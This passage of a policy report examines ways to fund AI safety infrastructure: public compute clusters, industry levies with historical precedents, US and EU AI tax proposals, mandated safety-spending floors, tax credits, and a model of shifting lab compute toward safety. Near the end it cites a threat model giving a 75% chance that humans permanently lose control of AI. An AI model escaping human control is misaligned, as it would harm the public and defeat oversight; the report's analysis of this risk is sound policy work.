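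A supplier can receive a large payment from a subsidised cluster and still gain little from the subsidy. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the subsidy mostly changes who gets the chips, whereas it brings Nvidia extra sales if the company has chips to spare. The Korean centre is also small compared with private demand. NVIDIA (2025) announced that the South Korean government and industry would add more than 260,000 of its processors. Even if the centre bought all of its first 15,000 processors from Nvidia, they would equal less than 6% of that total.

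Governments can also negotiate with alternative chip suppliers. South Korea has signed a partnership with AMD to explore combining AMD's processors with Korean-designed ones, so that the country doesn't depend on a single supplier. But the ministry had to drop its 50% target for Korean chips before anyone would bid for the national centre, so there is a limit to how much private partners will pay to develop a new supplier.

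A different complaint is that these clusters serve commercial users. In the EU this is intentional, since EuroHPC JU describes the gigafactories as predominantly market-driven. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, can become major customers and resell their share of the capacity. Some of the EU's rules on control and data don't apply to these services, but the requirement to screen users does. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories but in March asked for strong safeguards on which companies may join a consortium.

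Commercial customers pay most of the yearly cost, which keeps the public's bill down, but they become a problem if they take the computing hours that researchers need. South Korea plans discounts and vouchers for small firms, universities and research institutes, which will help with the price. But a voucher is of little use if the centre is full, and the private partners have a strong incentive to give priority to customers who pay the full rate.

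The case for treating these clusters as safety infrastructure is weak so far. None of the schemes appears to have published the share of computing time used for safety research. NSF counts 800 projects in total without separating out safety work, and the EU's tender divides public computing time by type of service. CalCompute's legal purpose includes safety, but it is broad enough that it could cover almost any responsible use of AI.

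Governments could fix this fairly cheaply while the contracts are still new by reserving a fixed share of the public hours for safety research and publishing how many hours safety researchers actually use. In the EU, the Public Governance Body already has to monitor which types of users have access to each gigafactory, so it would need to collect only a little more information.

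## Compulsory levies paid into a common fund

Frontier developers can decline to invest in a public computing cluster, but a levy requires every firm the law covers to pay, whether or not it values what the fund buys. In the five-developer example, this stops each company from saving 0.6 by leaving the cost to the others. But companies that can't leave have less influence over a fund that spends their money badly, and a government with a dependable source of income may be slow to check whether the facility still works.

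### Designing a levy

Lawmakers start by choosing what to base contributions on. Revenue is more dependable than profit, and companies already have to record it. Although profit may seem the fairest base, a levy on it would raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the companies that lawmakers most want to reach. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that these companies aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

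The next step is to set the rate. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. A levy of 0.1% would come to

0.001 × $47 billion = $47 million

or nearly five times the yearly allocation of CAISI, the American government's testing centre. The $47 billion is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so a levy on the previous year's actual revenue would raise much less from a company growing this fast.

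Lawmakers can also decide how much the fund needs and let the rate follow:

rate = yearly budget ÷ contribution base

A bipartisan draft bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 0.1% levy would need a base of $100 billion to raise that much each year. That base is a little more than twice Anthropic's figure for May.

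A levy is cheapest to collect when a few large firms pay it on behalf of many customers. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes such a tax on tokens. The cloud companies that run AI models would count the tokens and report to the government how much tax is due.

Ring-fencing reserves the money for its purpose. It requires a separate account and a law that settles who can authorise spending and what happens to money left over at the end of the year. Somebody then has to choose what to buy. The levy also needs a renewal date, a regular review or a vote of the firms that pay it. Otherwise they may keep paying for a facility that no longer does its job or never opened.

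### What became of four older levies

The American gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute in 1976. Interstate pipeline companies funded it by adding a surcharge of a cent or two per thousand cubic feet to the price of moving gas. Federal regulators reviewed the institute's budget every year. By the early 1990s the surcharge was raising roughly $200 million a year.

Over the same period, regulators were opening the pipelines to competition. Large customers could choose their supplier and often their route, so a pipeline company that collected the surcharge risked losing business to one that didn't. Large customers also objected to paying for research that might mainly help others. In 1998 regulators approved a settlement to phase out the surcharge, and the last payments ended in 2004.

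The Electric Power Research Institute, whose members paid voluntarily, lost much of its income in the same decade. The compulsory surcharge gave the gas institute more time to adjust but didn't save its funding, because the regulators who had approved the surcharge could end it once enough payers turned against it.

Congress created the Nuclear Waste Fund in 1982 and charged utilities a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. In return, the Energy Department was supposed to start taking their used fuel by the end of January 1998. The department never opened a repository for the fuel, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon the chosen site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Even so, the department kept collecting about $750 million a year.

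In November 2013 a federal appeals court told the department to propose cutting the fee to zero. The department had defended the fee with a forecast that the fund could end up anywhere between $2 trillion short and $4.9 trillion in surplus, a range the judges found too wide to be useful. The fee stopped in May 2014, when the fund held about $30 billion. General taxpayers have also paid more than $10 billion in damages and settlements to utilities because the government failed to take the fuel.

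Congress had put the money in a separate account but kept control over how much could be spent. The fees came in automatically and made the federal deficit look smaller, whereas every dollar the department spent on the repository needed an appropriation and competed with other programmes. An AI safety fund with the same rules could build up a large balance while its evaluators ran short of staff.

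The telephone Universal Service Fund has needed an ever higher levy rate to keep spending. It subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and usually pass the cost on to customers. The Federal Communications Commission resets the percentage every quarter to cover the fund's budget. The rate rose from under 6% in early 2000 to more than 36% in 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the fund's legality that year.

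Spending roughly doubled over that period, which explains only about a third of this sixfold rise on a logarithmic scale. The rest is mainly because the base shrank as customers moved from phone calls to internet services that don't count towards it. Higher rates may have pushed some of them to move sooner. If a fund's budget stays constant while its base shrinks by 8% a year, the rate doubles in a little over eight years.

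AI revenue is growing quickly, so the base for a levy on it wouldn't shrink at first. But it could shrink later if customers switched to models they run on their own machines, or if companies included AI in other products without charging separately for it. Keeping the fund's income steady therefore requires a broad definition of AI revenue and the power to update it.

Australian farmers have paid research levies for decades, and many vote on the rate. The money goes to 15 rural research and development corporations, each serving one industry or a group of industries. The government matches their research spending dollar for dollar, normally up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's production.

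Woolgrowers vote regularly on their levy, and larger payers have more votes. In 2018 they cut it from 2% of wool income to 1.5%. Farmers who think a corporation is wasting money can therefore vote to give it less without closing it, which gas customers couldn't do.

The public match may buy little extra research. In 2011 Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, concluded that the industries would have funded much of the work anyway. It recommended halving the cap on matching, but the government refused. A compulsory levy makes firms contribute even without a match, so the better reason to add public money is that people outside the industry benefit too.

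### Romer's investment boards

The economist Paul Romer designed a more flexible version in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (1993). Firms can ask the government to hold a vote on a tax to fund something their whole industry would use. If officials accept that the purpose is shared and enough firms vote in favour, every firm in the industry must pay the tax, including those that voted against it. Each firm chooses which of several competing boards receives its payment, rather than paying into the government's budget, and new boards can enter at any time.

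The compulsory tax solves the original free-riding problem, since all five developers in the example should vote for it even though none would pay it alone. Romer also wanted to keep politicians from directing the money to favoured projects. Competition between boards lets dissatisfied firms move their money. When LSI Logic and Micron disliked SEMATECH's research programme, they could only leave and stop paying. Under Romer's plan, they could have switched to a board that worked on manufacturing processes.

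But firms may still free-ride when they choose a board. Suppose each developer can send its unit either to a general testing board or to one that works mostly for that developer.

| Where one unit goes | Benefit to the developer that paid | Benefit to each of the other four | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General testing board | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Board that favours the payer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

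A developer that has to pay anyway will choose the second board, because 0.7 is more than 0.4. If all five do this, each gets 0.7 from its own board and 0.4 in total from the other four, for a net gain of only 0.1 after paying the tax. Each would have gained 1.0 if they had all chosen the general board. A government could limit this by requiring boards to share their results equally and to get their money from several unrelated firms, but it would then have to check that they complied.

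Competition among the boards is more dangerous when they evaluate the companies that fund them. A developer would have good reason to fund whichever board evaluated it most leniently, so strict boards could lose income even if no official interfered. Romer's plan is therefore better suited to funding research on testing methods than to funding the tests themselves. Developers could choose which research boards to fund, while a public authority assigned and paid the developers' evaluators.

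The vote doesn't protect people outside the industry either. Developers would vote down a facility that prevented serious harm to the public but saved them nothing. Two or three companies could also control an AI levy if votes were weighted by revenue, while many small firms could tax a few large ones if each firm had one vote. Requiring a majority by both revenue and number of firms would help, but it would make any levy harder to pass.

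### Proposals to tax AI

Most recent proposals for AI taxes are about jobs, electricity or the distribution of wealth. ITEP, a research group that favours higher taxes on capital, sorts the main options into sharing gains more fairly, charging for specific harms and giving the public a stake in AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) adds a purpose closer to shared safety infrastructure, which is to pay for the expertise, monitoring and audits that AI oversight requires. It also suggests that a tax on data centres' water or energy could fund a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots.

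| Proposal | Base and rate | What the money would pay for | Status | Would it fund safety capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Fees capped at the cost of running a state oversight office | Reviews, guidance and incident reporting | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Base undecided, no rate | Mainly worker training, energy and water | Policy roadmap | Possibly a little |
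| Massachusetts S.2630 | No levy | Grants for AI companies, research and entrepreneurship | Reported by a committee in October 2025 | Not specifically |
| Representative Greg Casar's token tax | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | Job programmes and a new labour agency | Introduced in August 2026 | No |
| Representative Andrea Salinas's electricity tax | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres above 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure | Introduced in August 2026 | No |
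| Senator Ron Wyden's data centre tax | Data centre operators' gross receipts, no rate | Undecided, with priority for people AI harms economically | White paper, August 2026 | Undecided |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's stock tax | 50% of the stock of AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million | Mainly payments to individuals | Introduced in June 2026 | Not its main purpose |
| Mistral's cultural levy | Revenue of commercial AI providers in Europe | New content and the cultural sector | Proposed by the company's chief executive | No |

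The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to funding safety capacity. Its April draft would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' safety certificates, publish anonymised incident reports, accredit outside certifiers and run confidential forums where developers could share safety practices. The division would have charged fees for this work. Legislators later dropped the division from the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version in September 2024.

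Even the April draft had the same weakness as the Nuclear Waste Fund. The fees would have gone into a dedicated account, but the division could have spent them only after the legislature appropriated the money. The cap on fees would have prevented a large surplus, but it would also have ruled out using them to build a shared facility that cost more than the office itself. The bill would have funded its public computing cluster, CalCompute, separately through the state budget, grants and donations.

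The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) would let officials spend money from its AI trust fund without a further appropriation, and unspent money would stay in the fund from year to year. But the fund would receive only appropriations, interest, gifts and similar contributions, so unlike in California, developers would not have to pay into it. A good levy would combine California's compulsory payments with Massachusetts's spending rules.

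Kelly's plan also has strong spending rules but no settled source of money. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America* proposes a federal trust fund that could spend without waiting for annual appropriations from Congress. Companies might pay according to their use of power, water and land, their profits from AI advertising tools or their windfall revenue, but Tax Foundation's *AI tax policy* notes that the plan doesn't specify the mechanism. His office's press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, lists "responsible deployment" among the fund's purposes, but the plan's main commitments are to workers and infrastructure.

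Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* cites the Universal Service Fund as a precedent for Kelly's plan, but warns that an industry tax could grow too large and pay for programmes of doubtful value. The fund's history makes the worry about growth reasonable. A cap on the rate would help, but the fund would then have to cut spending if the tax base shrank.

The bills in Congress could raise far more money than a testing centre needs. Salinas expects her electricity tax to bring in $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Less than 6% of that would cover $100 million a year for CAISI. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the forecast implies taxing about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, some of it used for websites and other services unrelated to AI. Faivre and Cen warn that separating AI from other uses is difficult, even though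 utilities can easily measure a data centre's total consumption.

Casar's token tax would be an awkward way to fund evaluators because its rate is linked to unemployment. That link makes sense for a jobs programme, since more people need help when unemployment rises. But a testing team needs to hire specialists for several years at a time, so its budget shouldn't depend on the labour market.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, wants every commercial provider in Europe, including foreign ones, to pay a share of revenue into a central fund. In return, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, developers would be protected from liability for training on material that is accessible online. This gives them a reason to support the levy, but the European Parliament has rejected the idea of a flat payment for a global licence and wants creators to be paid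 fairly. A safety levy could also attract support by offering legal protection to companies that pay. But this would be a bad trade if paying for evaluators excused a developer from acting on their findings.

### The compute tax

PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) explains that a "compute tax" can mean either a charge on the companies that run data centres or a charge on customers based on how much AI processing they use. Some proposals tax the computing power that developers use to train models, while others tax the tokens processed when people use the finished model. The difference matters because training and use could grow at very different speeds.

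Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on training discourages the work that improves models, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A token tax falls on both productive and wasteful uses. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes their comparison of taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

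Irwin and colleagues follow this advice by applying their token tax only to final consumption. For example, they would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. This avoids raising costs at every stage of production, but it would leave much of the revenue of developers that sell mainly to businesses untaxed. For a small safety levy, losing that part of the tax base would probably be worse than the distortion the exemption prevents.

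A percentage is also safer than a fixed charge per token. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent for each unit of data they process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*. A tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, while developers usually charge tens of dollars or less. A ten-thousandth of a cent would be $1 per million, which could still more than double the price of the cheapest models. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a tax of 10% of the bill, which would fall along with prices.

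### Levy or general taxation

Governments could instead pay for shared infrastructure out of general taxation. This would spread the cost widely, and governments would not have to decide what counts as an AI company. It would also avoid tying funding to the size of the industry rather than the cost of the work, which can leave a fund with more money than it can use or less than it needs.

Gordon and Patel favour stronger taxation of capital income over a special AI tax. They argue that an AI tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, because discouraging AI use reduces the revenue. This is a good argument against relying on an AI tax to fix the federal debt or pay for mass unemployment, but a much weaker one against a levy of 0.1%. If customers bore the whole cost and reduced their purchases by the same percentage, AI sales would fall by about 0.1%.

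Under the current tax system, an increase in CAISI's budget would come largely from workers. Ramzanali reports that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, while the leading AI developers pay no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali also cites $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Congress could raise $100 million without a new levy by cutting these tax breaks by about 0.13%.

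The choice between a levy and general taxation should depend partly on who benefits. Frontier developers get much of the value of shared tests, so it is reasonable to charge them for evaluation and incident reporting. General taxation is a better source of funding for emergency response, which protects everyone, and for academic computing clusters, which frontier developers hardly need.

A levy may not increase total funding by the full amount it raises. If it raised $47 million for CAISI and Congress then cancelled the centre's $10 million allocation, the centre would gain only $37 million. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the levy depend on a minimum public contribution, although a later Congress could change that rule.

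A levy might nevertheless be easier to pass than a safety law. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can approve tax and spending measures through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats after November's elections. That is enough for reconciliation but short of the 60 votes usually needed to overcome a filibuster. The president could still veto the bill, and the sponsors of this year's bills will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January.

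The bipartisan draft with $300 million for CAISI shows that general taxation is also a serious option. Its sponsors have since split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped in September to recombine them for a vote in December. Even if CAISI got all the money, it would still have to persuade Congress to renew the funding.

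### Whether levies protect large companies

Critics of AI regulation often warn that fixed costs favour large companies, and a flat fee would do so. A yearly charge of $5 million would take 10% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 million, but about 0.01% of Anthropic's $47 billion. New York could create a mild version of this problem if it splits its assessment equally among companies, though only those with revenue above $500 million would have to pay.

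A percentage levy with a threshold largely avoids it. The table compares a flat fee with three levies that exempt companies with revenue below $500 million. The graduated levy charges 0.05% on revenue between $500 million and $5 billion and 0.15% on anything above that.

| Yearly AI revenue | Flat fee | 0.1% of all revenue | 0.1% of revenue above $500 million | Graduated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
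| $50 million | $5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $600 million | $5 million | $600,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $5 million | $4.5 million | $2.25 million |
| $47 billion | $5 million | $47 million | $46.5 million | $65.25 million |

If the levy applies to all revenue once a company crosses the threshold, the company's bill jumps from zero to $500,000. Charging only for revenue above $500 million would remove this jump and reduce Anthropic's payment by only 1%. Few companies would hold back their growth to avoid the jump anyway, because the rate is so low. Sanders's bill would give companies a much stronger reason to stay below its threshold. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a company with gross receipts of $200 million would have to give up half its stock.

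Graduated rates shift more of the cost to the largest firms, but they also give companies a reason to split up. New York's rule of adding together the revenue of affiliated companies would prevent the simplest kind of split. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a graduated tax on data centres, in which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", according to Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Such a tax would target dominant AI developers less accurately, because a small company may rent space in a very large data centre.

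A revenue levy would also miss a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models but sells nothing. Anthropic's proposed federal rules avoid this gap by also counting research spending, and a levy could do the same by charging 0.1% of revenue or of research spending, whichever is larger. A laboratory with no sales and a research budget of $2 billion would then pay $2 million.

The levy's effect on new companies also depends on what the fund buys. A new company can't easily afford its own team of biosecurity testers, while a large developer can. If the levy pays for tests that small developers can use for free, it could make the market easier to enter. But large companies could turn the fund to their advantage if they controlled it and designed tests around their own products, so they shouldn't have the deciding vote on its spending.

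## Rules that each developer spend a minimum share on safety

Unlike a levy, a spending floor leaves the money under the company's control. The government doesn't have to set up a fund, and the people who know a model best decide how to study it. But the regulator has to decide which spending qualifies, and the company will argue for a wide definition.

Suppose three developers each have a $2 billion research budget, and a law requires each of them to spend at least 10% of it, or $200 million, on safety.

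| Developer | Safety spending before the law | Spending reported afterwards | How it complied | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 million | $200 million | Paid for new research | +$80 million |
| B | $120 million | $200 million | Relabelled existing work | 0 |
| C | $300 million | $200 million | Cut back to the minimum | −$100 million |
| Total | $540 million | $600 million | | −$20 million |

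Reported spending rises by $60 million, although the three companies together spend $20 million less on safety than before.

Developer B may be acting honestly. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests uses much the same methods as training it to follow instructions, and customers want both. Stopping thieves from copying a model protects both the public and the company's most valuable property. An official would have to decide how much of this work to count as safety spending while knowing far less about it than the company does.

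### Spending floors in India and Brazil

India's Companies Act of 2013 directed large or profitable companies to spend 2% of their profits on social purposes such as education, health and poverty relief, starting in the 2014–15 financial year. The 2% is calculated on average pre-tax profit over the previous three years, so one bad year doesn't eliminate the obligation. The rule applies to companies with a net worth above 5 billion rupees, sales above 10 billion or a net profit above 50 million (about $770,000 at the time), according to Dharmapala and Khanna's *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016).

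The rule was originally "comply or explain", which let a company spend less if its board gave reasons. A company that neither spent the money nor explained why risked a fine of 10,000 rupees plus 1,000 for each further day, or about $5,750 for a full year. Officials almost never punished anyone, according to *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022). Even so, companies' total reported spending roughly tripled, and many reported amounts close to 2% of profits, which they hadn't done before the law.

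Most companies hadn't had to disclose this spending before, so some of the rise could reflect better reporting. Dharmapala and Khanna avoided the problem by looking at India's 100 largest firms, which the securities regulator had made disclose their spending a year earlier. Firms that had been spending less than 2% spent more, while those that had been spending more than 2% cut back towards it. The increases were larger than the cuts, so the total rose. The cuts didn't seem to come from firms returning to normal after an unusually generous year.

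A later study by Rajgopal and Tantri, which Chhaochharia and colleagues cite, found that, relative to firms with low spending before the law, firms with high spending cut theirs by 27.8%. One possible reason is that generous spending had signalled that a company was doing well, and became a weaker signal once every company was expected to spend. An AI developer that uses its safety research to stand out from its rivals might also cut its spending under a similar rule.

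The rule also cost shareholders money. Dharmapala and Khanna compared the share prices of companies just above the 50-million-rupee profit threshold with those just below it. When the government announced the mandate in August 2010, the companies above the threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their value relative to the others. If a company gives up 2% of its profits every year and gets nothing back, its value should fall by about 2%, so these companies seem to have gained little from the spending. The cost of complying may explain why their value fell by more than 2%. Later steps in the bill's passage, which came after reports that the government would weaken the mandate, had no clear effect on share prices.

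The loss was concentrated among companies that advertised little. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also found that the mandate reduced company values. It found that the mandate hurt industrial firms and firms with high capital spending, but benefited consumer goods companies that had already been spending voluntarily.

None of this shows whether the money did any good. Companies didn't need an outside audit of their social spending, so managers could have exaggerated it or channelled some of it back to themselves. To check, Chhaochharia and colleagues looked at school records, since education accounted for 35% of the reported spending. They compared districts in the same state and at a similar stage of development that received different amounts. Each extra million rupees (about $15,000) was associated with 138 more pupils enrolled for a year, six more teachers and four more toilets.

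That is about 7,200 rupees per pupil, compared with median government spending of about 16,600 rupees per pupil across eight states in 2014–15. The comparison favours the companies, because adding a pupil to an existing school costs less than the average cost per pupil. Almost all the gains came in private schools without government support, so a government drive in the same districts is unlikely to explain them. Some companies may have inflated their figures, but most of the reported education spending seems to have been real.

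India also limits relabelling by excluding spending that benefits a company's own employees or improves its own business, such as reducing pollution from its factories. This wouldn't work well for AI, because the equivalent rule would exclude a developer's work on making its own models safe, which is much of what a spending floor should increase.

Parliament tightened the rule in 2019. Companies that don't spend the required amount within a set time must now transfer the rest to a government fund; they can no longer keep the money by explaining why they didn't spend it. An AI law could similarly send any shortfall to a fund for independent evaluators. Companies would then save nothing by missing the target, but they could still avoid the transfer by relabeling other spending as safety spending.

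Brazil's oil contracts require producers to spend a fixed share of the revenue from their most productive fields on research and development. Part of the money must go to universities and institutes that the oil regulator has accredited. The regulator reviews the companies' reports and can refuse to count spending that doesn't qualify. Requiring payments to outside institutions makes it harder for companies to relabel other spending as research, because the recipients can confirm whether they were paid. But because the minimum is tied to revenue, companies can spend less on research when the oil price falls, even if the research costs as much as before.

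### A minimum share of AI compute

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Companies appear to spend far less. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on staff's best efforts to label their work, that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Compute is only part of a research budget, but the gap is large. Companies could close some of it by relabelling existing work, because "ethical use" is a broad term.

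In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily promised 20% of its secured compute to safety research. The most detailed proposal for a compulsory minimum is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026. The minimum would start at around 5% of a developer's compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to make their models more capable. The government would adjust the rules until they produced useful safety research and then raise the minimum, perhaps to 25%. A developer could comply by publishing the research it did with this compute or by donating the compute to safety nonprofits.

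A 5% minimum might not require much more safety research than Anthropic already does. Gan uses the company's accounts to calculate that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If research used 73% of Anthropic's compute and safety used 6% of that, safety used about 4.4% of the total. A 25% minimum would require nearly six times as much. But even a 5% minimum would require Anthropic to publish the research or give the compute away, which could be a much bigger change than the extra 0.6 percentage points.

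AI Futures Project wants the safety minimum partly to slow AI development. In its main example, developers would also have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. These high minimums would apply once AI could fully automate software engineering. For now, the group recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

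*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking companies to move resources only once there is evidence of danger. The government would identify the riskiest ways of using AI to automate AI research and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed it, the government would give it incentives to shift computing power and staff towards safety research or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI.

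A threshold avoids imposing costs while the risk is low, but the government has to notice in time that a company has crossed it, and the company then has to expand its safety research quickly. A permanent floor, even a low one, would give the company trained staff and some experience working with auditors by then.

### Publication instead of a definition of safety

AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research. Companies know more than the regulator about their own work, and most projects probably involve both kinds of research. The group proposes making companies publish the work, so that they have little reason to use the safety allocation for anything else.

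A developer that secretly used some of the compute reserved for safety to find a cheaper way to train models would gain an advantage over its rivals if it could keep the discovery to itself. If it had to publish, its rivals would get the discovery for free while it bore the whole cost of the research. Requiring publication is like raising the spillover β towards 1 in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of joint research. With this requirement, an auditor only has to check that the developer has published its results, instead of deciding whether each project is really about safety.

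AI Futures Project would require companies to publish all results and code from the safety compute. Exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built, would need approval in advance. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions in particular cases. The auditors would have access to the full records and would be instructed to make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities.

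AI Futures Project itself worries that too much openness could make the research less useful. If a developer has to publish everything, it may not let its safety researchers use the code and algorithms behind its products, because rivals could copy them. The researchers would then have to work on older or simplified systems, and their findings might not apply to the models people use. Allowing more redactions would solve this but make it easier to hide capability research. The group says it is unsure how best to balance these risks.

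Requiring publication also gives companies no particular reason to do good safety research. A developer could use up its allocation on large, repetitive experiments that nobody needs, and publish every result. It could also delay publishing a discovery until it had built it into its next product. Even a six-month head start could be valuable in a fast-moving industry, so the rule would need a deadline.

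Donating compute to nonprofits avoids some of these problems, because a nonprofit would choose its own experiments and complain if the promised machines didn't arrive. But the nonprofit would need researchers who know how to use the machines, and a company might give its compute to the groups least likely to criticise it. The government could address this favouritism by having an independent body distribute the donations, as NSF's computing programme does for academic researchers.

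AI Futures Project considers another version competitive with its preferred one. Companies could keep their safety research private, but outside auditors would check that it was really about safety and estimate how much any discoveries about capabilities would be worth to the company. The government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would let researchers work on the real production systems, but the auditors would have to make the difficult judgements that publication was supposed to avoid. Both versions also need a reliable way to measure a company's total compute use.

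### A tax credit for spending above a baseline

Governments could instead reward companies for increasing their safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax credit of 25% on qualifying spending above the previous year's level. Companies would have to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy for managing their models' risks. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

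Paying only for increases is meant to avoid rewarding spending that would have happened anyway, but a baseline that moves every year weakens the incentive. A company that raises its spending from $100 million to $150 million gets a credit of $12.5 million. If it then keeps spending $150 million a year, it gets no further credit.

Suppose a company whose safety budget grows every year spends one extra dollar this year only. It gets 25 cents more in credit this year, but the extra dollar also raises next year's baseline, so its credit that year is 25 cents smaller. At an interest rate of 8%, the company's net gain is less than 2 cents. A company could do better by alternating its safety spending between $100 million and $150 million, which would earn it $12.5 million every second year. Using a fixed baseline, or an average of several years, would make alternating less attractive.

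A credit with a baseline in dollars can also reward a company just for growing. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in a year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, according to the accounts Gan cites. If a company's safety spending also quadrupled, from $100 million to $400 million, it would receive a $75 million credit even though safety's share of its spending hadn't changed. To reward a change in priorities, the baseline would have to be a share of the company's research budget.

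Developers could also easily relabel other work as safety research. The credit covers eight areas, including data privacy, bias and human–AI collaboration, and research on how people work with AI could be product design. The tax authorities would administer the credit and could consult agencies such as NIST on what qualifies, but they would still have to judge work that AI researchers themselves might disagree about.

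The credit probably wouldn't persuade developers to pay for research that mainly helps others. In the five-developer example, the government had to cover 60% of the cost before paying made sense. A 25% credit would be enough only if a developer already got back at least 75 cents for every dollar it spent. The credit may also be worth little to developers that owe no federal corporate income tax. Americans for Responsible Innovation doesn't say whether they could receive it as cash.

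### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can do more safety research only by serving customers less or doing less capability research. Gan's paper compares these options in a model of one AI laboratory during a dangerous period of rapid progress. The period begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

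At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan took both figures from a worked example by AI Futures Project and did not estimate them independently. The laboratory starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

The danger at any moment is

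monthly risk = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from operating a model at its current level of capability, and k is the risk from making it more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress therefore leaves people exposed to each model for longer, but it also gives researchers more time to learn before the next advance. If s is the share of compute used for safety, knowledge grows each month by

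0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]

At the starting share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns by studying the models it already runs. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan chose 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a figure that also came from AI Futures Project's example. Gan made the assumption that this figure applied to a pause.

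The regulator tries to minimise the risk within two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability can come more than 12 months late.

Taking compute from customers gives them less service now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research reduces the risk by 25% more for the same amount of compute, because safety researchers also gain time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when the laboratory can stop its capability research and use that compute to serve them.

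The better choice therefore depends on how much compute customers could use at the end. In Gan's main example, the break-even point is 63.5% of the laboratory's total. If customers could use more than that, finishing sooner is valuable to them, so it is better to take the compute from customers now. If they could use less, they lose little by waiting, and capability research should give up some of its compute.

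The timing of safety research matters a lot in this model. The first plan below adds no safety research. Each of the others takes all the extra compute from customers and reduces their service by the same amount.

| Plan | Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
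| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

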